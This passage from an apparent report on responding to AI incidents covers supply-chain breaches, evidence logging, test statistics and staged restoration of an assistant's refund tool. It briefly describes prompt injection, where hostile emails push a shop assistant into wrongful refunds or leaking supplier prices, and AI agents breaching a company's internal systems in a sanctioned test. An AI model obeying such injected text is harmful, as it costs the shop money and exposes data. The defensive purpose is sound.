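To contain a malicious software package, OWASP's guide recommends finding every version of it in development and live systems, checking whether it has spread through shared model files, and working out which teams use it. These steps help measure how much is affected, but none stops a package that is already running. A company should first disconnect the affected machines and revoke the secrets they held. It can also block the web domains the package contacts, which the guide recommends only for models supplied through an API.

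Rechecking outputs is the hardest part to do in full. The assistant sends 57,600 replies a day, so a week-long breach would leave about 400,000 to check. The guide suggests running outputs past another provider, but two models often disagree for reasons unrelated to a breach. If vendor B's model flagged 5% of ordinary replies, staff would have to read 2,880 a day.

A random sample is quicker, but it is likely to miss rare faults. If someone had altered one reply in 100, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered reply about 95% of the time. If the alteration affected one reply in 10,000, perhaps because it needed a trigger phrase, the chance would be 3%. The shop should therefore start with the outputs that led to actions. It can compare every refund with the warehouse's records without using any model, then check the text that the assistant saved to memory, and sample the rest. None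 of this is necessary if the intruder reached only the vendor's customer list.

OWASP advises customers to get a written closure statement from the vendor before reconnecting. They should also verify the signature or checksum of any updated software and compare its behaviour with a known baseline. The statement is useful in a later dispute, but the technical checks matter more because the vendor may be mistaken about its own systems, as Cline was about its keys.

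### LiteLLM: a malicious gateway package

In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, software that many companies use as a model gateway, to PyPI, the public store from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that both versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, contained code designed to collect the secrets on a machine, including API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and send them to a domain that resembled the company's own. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, also tentatively traces the attack to the earlier compromise of Trivy.

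The accounts differ on how long the danger lasted. LiteLLM puts the upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and says PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for Britain's National Health Service, gives 13:38 UTC for the quarantine, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's list of people who may be affected covers installations up to 16:00.

A company that installed the package at 13:00 would be safe according to the first account but not the others. When accounts differ like this, the company should use the longest period. At worst, staff will spend an afternoon replacing keys that nobody stole. The scanning scripts on LiteLLM's page search from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC by default, so a company using them to find affected machines would miss an installation at 13:00 unless it extended the search period.

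The package could also steal secrets from machines that never ran a gateway, such as a developer's laptop or a build server. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the second version was enough to trigger the theft, even if no program used it. Some companies had LiteLLM only because another tool, such as a framework for building agents, had installed it. Staff had to search for the package itself, since a list of suppliers might not include it.

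LiteLLM told affected users to replace all secrets on the machine first, then look for the malicious file. Cancelling the old secrets first is right, but Schaumann reports that the package also installed a backdoor. If staff put new keys on a machine that still has the backdoor, the attackers may get those too. A safer order has four steps:

1. Disconnect every machine that installed either version.
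2. Cancel all the secrets they held, working from a clean machine.
3. Rebuild the affected machines with a version that LiteLLM has verified.
4. Only then give them new secrets.

Failing over to the other vendor would not have helped. Neither vendor was at fault, and if the shop had kept its keys to both on an affected machine, the attackers would have had both sets.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made copy of the gateway) were safe because the image's components were pinned to specific versions. Customers who stayed on an earlier version of the package were also safe. Pinning versions protected both groups without anyone having to act. To contain the problem on its own side, LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials and paused all releases until 30 March, when it published a clean version from a rebuilt release system.

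### Salesloft Drift and Mixpanel: stolen tokens and stolen contacts

The two breaches of 2025 began at suppliers that customers might not have considered part of their AI systems. Drift, a Salesloft product, is a chat assistant for business websites. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, so Drift held tokens that gave access to those records.

Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens that linked Drift to Salesforce. This response was quick but too narrow, because the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection. Google discovered this later, and on 28 August it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A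 company that had cut only the Salesforce link had left its other links open for eight more days. If attackers steal one kind of token from a vendor, the customer should revoke all of that vendor's tokens and restore each link when the vendor can show that it is safe.

Revoking the tokens did not protect secrets in the data the attackers had already copied. Cloudflare, one of the victims, reported that the attackers had taken the text of its support cases, where customers sometimes paste passwords and keys. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, although it had seen no misuse. It learned of the theft on 23 August, three days after the Drift tokens had stopped working, so by then the secrets in the stolen data were the more urgent concern. Similarly, the shop would search its support mailbox for passwords as soon as it learned that someone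 had copied the mailbox.

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study visits to its developer website. According to OpenAI, Mixpanel discovered on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had exported some of its data, and gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI told its customers the next day. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations, passwords or API keys.

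OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and advised customers to watch for fraudulent messages. It did not recommend replacing keys or passwords. This was proportionate, because replacing a key that had not leaked would have protected nobody. Customers who switched off OpenAI's models would have lost the service and still faced the same risk of fraud, since the attacker already had the email addresses. But for the 16 days before Mixpanel gave OpenAI the data, customers had no particular reason to suspect a convincing message about their OpenAI account.

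The Drift customers had to act within hours and the OpenAI customers had to do very little, though both could have received much the same email about a security incident at a supplier. A team that gets such an email should therefore immediately ask whether the supplier holds a key to any of the team's systems. If it does, and the supplier can't rule out that the attacker took the key, the team should revoke it without waiting for more details.

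### The October 2026 intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was testing under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and administration. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic said the agents did not reach customers' conversations, Claude's replies, source code or model weights.

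Some customer information was exposed. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the systems held business contacts for some customers and partners, as well as basic account records.

If the shop had been an Anthropic customer, suspending Claude would have been a mistake. Anthropic had closed the routes by the time the news came out, and told the Washington Post that it had no evidence of anyone else using them (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Moving to vendor B for two days at half the usual capacity would have cost the shop $120,000, assuming that losing half the service costs half as much as a full stop. The move would have protected almost nothing, because the agents had already reached the contact details and had not reached the conversations.

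The assurance about conversations and weights came from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the intrusion look small. Cathedral had an interest in making it look large, and Anthropic accused it of exaggerating, but Cathedral's draft report did not list customers' conversations or model weights among its finds. That makes the assurance more believable. The two sides disagreed about whether Cathedral had disclosed all its actions, so a customer had good reason to ask for more detail.

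A sensible response would have taken the shop an hour or two:

- Warn staff about messages that claim to come from Anthropic, and confirm any change to payment details by calling a number the shop already has.
- Ask Anthropic in writing whether the shop's records were among those reached, and whether the affected systems held any API keys, sign-in details or notes from meetings with the shop.
- Check the account for unfamiliar users, new keys and unusual use.
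- Replace the API key at a quiet time. The reports do not mention stolen keys, so the shop can treat this as routine maintenance.

The question about meetings matters because a sales call can cover a customer's plans or how its systems fit together. The shop cannot take back that information, but it can replace any password someone mentioned.

Anthropic was a customer of vulnerable vendors and responded proportionately. According to 凤凰网, it disabled the affected business software until the vendors had confirmed their fixes, but kept Claude running. Neither Anthropic nor Cathedral named the vendors, so other companies could not tell whether they used the same software, though they could still ask their own vendors whether the weaknesses affected them.

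Customers can also reduce what a future breach at a vendor would expose. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a way to use customer-controlled cloud storage for the data it needs to detect misuse. An intruder at Anthropic would then find less to copy, but the customer would have to protect the storage.

If Anthropic had later found that the intruders had gained access to API keys, the shop should have revoked its key immediately and run on vendor B until it had a safe replacement. If the intruders had been able to change the model or the software that runs it, the shop should have moved all its work to vendor B, stopped automatic refunds and begun checking every refund issued since the intrusion started.

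## Saving evidence and checking that containment worked

Containment can destroy the records that show what went wrong. When the shop ends the six conversations behind its wrongful refunds and clears the assistant's memory, it may delete the only copy of the text that caused the refunds. Published guidance conflicts on whether to save evidence or contain the failure first. The Coalition for Secure AI lists "forensic copies before containment", meaning copies that investigators can rely on later. Microsoft prioritizes containment and investigates in parallel.

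### Whether to copy or contain first

Saving evidence first can delay containment by an hour. A runbook on DZone, a site for software developers, reserves the first hour for preserving evidence and starts containment in the second. During that delay, the shop would have sent another 240 false promises. The runbook's reason is that a company without evidence cannot defend itself to a regulator. That may be true, but the regulator would probably also ask why the company left the system running.

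The two sides are partly talking about different actions. Microsoft's examples of containment, such as disabling a feature or throttling access, delete nothing, while the Coalition's include resetting memory and purging conversation history, which delete data. A team can therefore cut off access first, then copy the evidence, then delete. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends much the same order for an agent with a hidden fault that a trigger could set off. Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise advise revoking credentials and restricting outgoing traffic while preserving the session. In the shop, revoking the refund key leaves the emails, the memory and the open conversations unchanged.

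Killing a program wipes its working memory, which can destroy evidence. In *CUSTOS*, Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026) lost the evidence in all 1,000 trials when they started copying the memory and killing the program at the same moment, but saved it in all 1,000 when the kill waited for the copy to finish. In a separate comparison, waiting added 0.14 seconds. The experiments used ordinary software, not AI systems, and a hostile program could still erase its own memory in about 3 milliseconds, before the copy finished.

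Automatic snapshots avoid the wait but can miss evidence. In the same study, snapshots every one or two seconds saved long-lived evidence in all 200 trials but never caught a network connection that the attack had just opened. Continuous logging captures some of what snapshots miss because it records each event as it happens. Srinivasan and Paramadilok's design combines a permanent log of decisions with a time limit on copying. When the limit expires, containment goes ahead even if the copy is incomplete. For serious harm, the limit can be zero.

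This settles most of the disagreement if the company built the logging and copying beforehand. Copying by hand is much slower. If copying takes 20 minutes and a leak exposes 40 customer records a minute, the delay exposes another 800. NIST warns that delaying containment to watch an attacker can be dangerous because the attacker may get further in. When copying would prolong serious harm, the team should contain the failure at once, write down what it did and when, and copy whatever evidence is left. Losing evidence may keep the service restricted for longer, but that is better than exposing more home addresses.

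Repairs, by contrast, can usually wait until the evidence has been copied. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities. The provider must also inform them before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This second requirement concerns investigations, so it does not appear to forbid an emergency stop.

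### What disappears first

Saul writes of AI records in the AWS slides, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." This is true of most finished conversations, but a team can still export one that is open. The table lists evidence roughly in the order it disappears, soonest first.

| Evidence | What destroys it | How to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Ending a session that nobody logged | Log both at the gateway, or export open sessions before ending them |
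| Memory | A reset, or a later conversation that overwrites it | Keep dated copies and a log of every change |
| Tool calls | Restarting an application that keeps its own log | Log each request and result somewhere else |
| Retrieved documents | Correcting the file or rebuilding the index | Log which passages each reply used, and keep old versions |
| Configuration | A new release or a rollback | Keep every numbered release, with settings such as the temperature |
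| Logs held by the vendor | The vendor's deletion schedule | Ask the vendor the same day to preserve them |

AI Investigations also recommends saving the live session first and the vendor's records last, though it suggests that vendors may delete their records within 30 days. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging changes to plugins too. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists both snapshots and write logs among the tools for recovering memory. The shop needs both because a nightly snapshot would miss a note that the assistant saved at 10 a.m. and overwrote at noon.

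The Cloud Security Alliance adds the identity of the user or system behind each interaction, since other systems' logs may name only the assistant.

A log is useful only if investigators can connect its entries. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) points out that a tool log can show what an agent submitted and what came back, while the agent's explanation shows only what the agent said. If the assistant's explanation cites "in-3", the log must show which email had that label. The shop should give every email, passage and refund an identifier and store it with each step.

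The assistant must not be able to change the log. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording events outside the agents' reach and numbering the entries in order, so that a deletion leaves a visible gap. The log still won't show actions taken through an unrecorded route, such as a direct call to vendor A with a forgotten key.

### Logs and privacy

The main obstacle to saving the text of each email is that it contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, which would be exposed if the log leaked. Storage is a smaller problem. At 57,600 emails a day and about 20 kilobytes of text for each, the shop would add roughly 1.2 gigabytes a day.

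Privacy protections can slow an investigation. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's replies worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company restricted engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those users had not sent in as feedback. This protected users, but it also kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to find the bugs.

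Microsoft wants companies to settle this conflict before an incident and expects both sides to compromise. The Cloud Security Alliance would keep the logs but protect them as archives of sensitive data. The shop could remove card numbers before storing the logs, require a second person's approval to open a conversation, and record who opened it.

How long to keep the text depends on how late companies discover their incidents. Asana's bug had been live for 34 days when the company found it, and the Instagram attacks went on for 44 days. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the beginning of either one. Keeping the text for 90 days would have covered both, but the shop would then hold about 5.2 million customer emails.

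Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the content for a limited time and its hashes for years. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. If a customer produces an old email, the shop can use the hash to check whether it matches the one the assistant received. The shop cannot recover a deleted email from its hash, so someone should pause deletion of the affected records as soon as an incident begins.

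### Why one clean test proves little

Once the team has contained an incident, someone will probably resend the hostile email to see what happens. If the assistant behaves well, that is only weak evidence. Suppose it fails at random on a share *p* of requests. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

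The approximation works well once *n* is above about 30. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a clean set of tests would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a system that fails several hundred times a day could also pass all 300 tests.

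The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs shows how tests can fail to be independent. It sent some requests to the wrong type of server, and a user's follow-up requests then tended to go to the same server. A tester who sent 300 messages in one conversation could have stayed on a healthy server the whole time and learned little more than from one message.

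That bug initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. A test of 300 independent requests would still have had about a 9% chance of missing it, and a tester whose request reached the wrong server might not have noticed a slightly worse answer. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the bug more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. A clean result therefore applies only to the system as it was during the test.

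Tests must also match what customers use. Anthropic's tests and staff missed all three Claude Code faults in 2026, and InfoQ (2026) attributes this to differences between what staff and customers were using. The shop should test the current release through the live gateway, using real emails with personal details removed.

Random tests can't establish a limit on what an attacker can do, no matter how many are run. An attacker who finds one rare wording that works can use it in every email, so the shop still needs the refund system to check for a recorded return or lost parcel.

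### Watch periods and the decision to lift containment

A watch period is a set time after a change when staff look for signs that the problem has returned. Real traffic provides far more cases than a tester could write. Microsoft calls for a watch period after each of its three stages, with written criteria for ending it.

The monitoring period should be long enough to include the conditions that caused the fault. If the shop's problem appears only when the weekly price list arrives, three days without it don't show that containment worked. An attacker may also wait. At Cline, the malicious release came eight days after the first containment step, so a one-week watch would have ended before it.

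The team should avoid unrelated changes during the watch. If the shop installs a new model halfway through, the earlier results no longer apply to the system customers are using, so the count should start again.

Portland State University's *Incident Response* recommends that a playbook state in advance what counts as a clean system. Otherwise, a team under pressure to restore a service can easily persuade itself that the latest test was good enough. NIST adds that staff should check backups before restoring from them, check the restored system before putting it online, and confirm with its owner that it works.

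The Coalition for Secure AI calls for leadership approval at key stages of recovery. Lifting containment should require more approval than imposing it, because a mistaken restart can bring back the original harm, while an unnecessary stop usually interrupts service for a few hours. The engineer should confirm that the technical conditions are met, and a manager responsible for the business should accept the remaining risk. The person on duty should be able to stop the system again without their approval.

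### Switching the refund connector back on

The shop's assistant normally proposes about 300 refunds a day. Leaving the connector off until the shop is certain would cost $12,000 a day, and would produce no evidence about how the assistant handles refunds. It is better to restore the function in steps that limit the damage from a mistake:

| Step | Shortest time | Conditions for starting | Who signs off |
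|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant proposes refunds, and staff pay them | 1 day | The team has saved the evidence, removed the hostile emails and memory entries, and confirmed that the old key fails | Support lead |
| A person approves each refund in the refund system | 3 days | The new check rejected every test attack, and staff found no wrongful proposal that it would have let through | Support lead and engineer |
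| Refunds up to $50 go out automatically, and a person approves the rest | 3 days | No wrongful proposal got past the check among about 1,200 | Engineer and head of operations |
| All refunds go out automatically, and software compares them with warehouse and carrier records each night | 14 days | The small automatic refunds were all correct | Engineer and head of operations |

The assistant has no working refund key during the first day, so staff can safely send it the original hostile email and dozens of rewritten versions, then run any refund it proposes through the new check without issuing the refund. They should also try awkward orders, such as a two-parcel order where the customer returned only one parcel. A correct rejection by the check is much stronger evidence than a refusal from the model, because the check is ordinary software that gives the same answer for the same order record.

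If reviewers find no wrongful refunds in one day's 300 proposals, the upper bound on the rate of wrongful refunds is 1%, or three a day. After four such days and 1,200 proposals, the bound falls to 0.25%, or less than one a day. These figures assume that the reviewers notice every wrongful refund and that the four days are typical. If the incident happened just before Christmas, the shop should repeat the review when the January returns arrive.

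If the refund system rejects a request, containment has worked, but a sudden run of rejections may mean the attacker is back. If a wrongful refund gets past the check, the support lead should revoke the key again. The team should then save the new evidence, find out how the refund got through, return to the first step and reset the count to zero.

When the last 14 days have passed without a wrongful refund, the head of operations can close the incident. The engineer files the record of what happened and restarts the normal deletion schedule, keeping only the customer emails that the shop still needs for a dispute or a regulator.

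## What is known about whether playbooks work

The shop's playbook, including its plan for restoring refunds, is sensible on paper. But nobody seems to have compared real AI incidents handled with and without a playbook to see which did less harm. Most research so far has measured easier things, such as experts' opinions or how consistently people classify an incident.

### Why experts favour playbooks

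A research agenda published in July 2026 ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among proposals for improving AI security. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked 14 experts from industry, government and civil society to rate how important each proposal was. Seven other experts estimated the effort it would take, and two researchers counted the projects already under way. The score combines all three:

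$$\text{Cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing projects} + 1)}$$

The experts rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. On the converted scale, playbooks averaged 11.5, while the top proposal, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, averaged 46.9. The high rank of playbooks must therefore come from the formula's denominator, meaning that the experts thought the work was fairly easy, that few others were doing it, or both.

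The ranking is also fragile. Playbooks came fourth on the raw scores but rank higher in the published table, which leaves out a proposal that also appears in the list of the most important ones. An average above 10 is possible only if at least one expert gave the top rating. If that expert had chosen the next rating down, the playbooks' score would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.44 or less, and playbooks would have dropped out of the top ten.

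The experts judged whether the work deserves more investment, not whether playbooks reduce harm. Gekker and colleagues themselves want studies and exercises to validate playbooks before organisations adopt them widely.

### Whether people can follow a playbook

In January 2026 Tuscano and Pagna Disso published a framework that sorts generative AI incidents into six recurring types and gives responders a structured playbook. It is meant for problems such as stolen data, spreading misinformation and prompts that gain extra privileges. Security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies helped evaluate it through simulated incidents and expert reviews. The framework scored 0.88 for agreement between raters and 86.4 for usability, and responders resolved incidents faster with it than with baseline procedures. The abstract does not include the size of the improvement.

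The agreement score is a statistic called kappa. It measures how often people choose the same label, after allowing for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they sort incidents into six equally common types, they would agree by chance on one case in six, so a kappa of 0.88 means that they agree on 90% of cases. Agreement matters for a playbook because staff on different shifts should choose the same first action for the same incident.

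However, responders can agree and still be wrong. Two of them might both classify the shop's high bill as resource exhaustion while the leak of supplier prices continues.

The usability score comes from the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree with ten statements, such as that they would need help to use the system. Their answers produce a score from 0 to 100. The average is usually put at about 68, so 86.4 is high. But instructions can be easy to follow and still lead to the wrong action. Cloudflare's staff were following a written procedure when they caused the company's outage in December 2025.

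Resolution time is closer to what matters, but it includes repair as well as containment, and a team can shorten it by restoring a service too early. Participants in a simulation also know that something is wrong, whereas Meta took about 44 days to discover the Instagram attacks. A playbook that begins with an alert would not have shortened that delay.

### What companies are reported to do

News reports give some idea of how companies respond outside simulations. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. A language model read one news article for each entry and listed what anyone had done in response. It found no response in 2,803. The model then classified the responses in all but nine of the remaining articles, leaving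 6,893 entries with up to five labels each.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries, depending on the collection |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction of a system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Restriction is the closest match to containment. It includes switching off a feature, withdrawing a service or pausing it in one country, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. Restrictions appear in 14% to 18% of all 9,705 entries, though some of the articles with no response did not describe an actual incident.

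The figure of about a fifth does not reliably show how often companies contain their AI incidents. A company can revoke a key without telling reporters, whereas lawsuits are public. The article is also the first one linked to the entry, so it may have appeared before the company acted, but some articles report only a promise. Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether anyone had carried out a reported restriction, or whether it had worked.

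The labels miss some restrictions and wrongly record others. The publisher of the technology site CNET paused its AI-written articles after readers found mistakes in them, but neither of the CNET entries examined is labeled as a restriction. An entry about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer is labeled as one because the article mentions that Apple had suspended an unrelated news tool.

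Two annotators who independently labeled the same 300 entries also disagreed about what counts as a restriction on a system or feature. One found a restriction in 39 entries and the other in 56. Their kappa for that label was 0.71, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

Even a complete and accurate record of responses would not show which ones work, because companies respond more drastically to worse incidents. Suppose a full shutdown halves the number of people harmed, and companies use it only for incidents that would otherwise harm 1,000 people and do nothing about incidents that would harm 100. The record would then show 500 people harmed per incident with a shutdown and 100 per incident without one, so shutting down would look five times worse than doing nothing.

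Popchanovska and colleagues propose linking each response to what happened next, including how long the harm lasted and whether similar incidents followed. These links would make the collection much more useful, provided researchers compared incidents that were about equally serious when the company acted.

### How quickly teams contain an incident

To compare response times, researchers have to measure them between the same two points. In *Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response*, Abid and Nanda (2025) propose measuring containment latency, the time from when a team first detects the misuse of an AI tool to when it cuts off the intruder's access to that tool. They rate up to 10 minutes as good, 11 to 20 as moderate and anything longer as poor. These limits come from expert judgement, and Abid and Nanda call for real data to test them.

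The paper applies the measure to two invented incidents. In one, an intruder at a financial firm uses Microsoft Copilot to write 45 fraudulent emails in the finance chief's name. In the other, a contractor who still has access after leaving a law firm uses Google's Gemini to process more than 200 confidential documents.

| | Financial firm | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Time before detection | 40 minutes | 18 hours |
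| Containment latency | 65 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Total | 1 hour 45 minutes | 18 hours 22 minutes |

Abid and Nanda rate the law firm's containment as moderate, although 22 minutes is poor by their own limits. The larger problem is that the law firm looks about three times as fast as the financial firm, even though its intruder had ten times as long to do damage. A company that judged its team on latency alone would have little reason to improve its monitoring, so it should also record the time before detection.

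People can also disagree about when to start measuring response time. Cline acted quickly after Khan's public warning but weeks after his private one. The end point is also unclear, because removing the agent did not disable a key it may have exposed. A better end point is when the harm stops, though staff can often establish that only afterwards.

Latency also leaves out the incidents that a team never contains. The automation in Canale's simulation would move a team from poor to good on Abid and Nanda's scale, even though it contained only about half as many attacks. Any report of containment times should therefore include the number of incidents the team never contained.

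Most of the available figures for real companies come from accounts of single incidents or people's own estimates. In ISACA's poll, for example, many respondents who believed they could halt an AI system within an hour may never have timed it, because few organisations regularly test their shutdown procedures. The poll also does not compare organisations that have a playbook with those that don't.

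### What a convincing trial would compare

A fair test would assign teams at random to two groups and give both the same simulated incidents. One group would use its ordinary incident plan, and the other would use an AI playbook with a default action for each failure class. Both groups should have the same logs, switches and amount of training. If only the playbook group can revoke a connector's key, it will be hard to tell whether a better result came from the playbook or from that access.

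The trial's main measure should be the harm that teams fail to prevent plus the cost of lost service, as in the earlier cost model. If the trial measured only speed, teams would score best by shutting everything down at the first alarm. The scorers should not know which group each team is in.

The choice of incidents matters too, because a playbook will do well if every incident fits neatly into one of its classes. Gekker and colleagues suggest exercises on model theft and compromised training pipelines, which suit companies that build models. For a company like the shop, a trial could include these:

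| What is happening | First sign | The mistake to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction is sending out supplier prices | A high bill | Setting a rate limit and doing nothing else |
| Customers are writing twice as often before Christmas | A high bill | Stopping a healthy assistant |
| Someone has edited the returns policy by mistake | Promises of refunds that the shop does not owe | Debating the cause while the promises continue |
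| An intruder has copied a key | An alert about a hostile email | Blocking the email but leaving the key active |

The first two start with the same sign but need different responses. Without the second, the trial could not show whether a playbook makes teams stop systems too readily.

The number of teams a trial needs depends on how much the teams differ and how large an effect it has to detect. Suppose that harm varies so much between teams that about two thirds of them fall within a factor of 2.2 of the typical result. A trial would then need about 21 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a playbook that halves the harm, and about 200 in each group for the same chance of detecting one that reduces it by a fifth. A study with a dozen teams could therefore easily fail to detect the benefit of a worthwhile playbook.

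Zhan and colleagues' smart-home experiment follows part of this design, since it compared different first actions against the same fault. But software carried out each action at a fixed time, so the experiment did not test whether people under pressure would choose the right action, which is what a playbook is supposed to help them do.

Simulations have their own weakness, because participants expect trouble. A large cloud company could get better evidence by introducing a playbook to its teams in random order over a year, then comparing real incidents at teams that already had it with those at teams still waiting. The study would need many incidents and a consistent way of recording harm across teams. Microsoft's researchers have compared how long AI incidents and other cloud incidents take to mitigate, so a company of that size probably has much of the data.

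The shop is too small for any of this, but it can time its own drills. It assumes staff need 15 minutes to find and revoke the refund key. If they take 40 minutes in a drill, a full stop becomes the cheaper choice once harm exceeds about $26,700 an hour, instead of $36,800. The shop should then either update its playbook or make the key easier to find.
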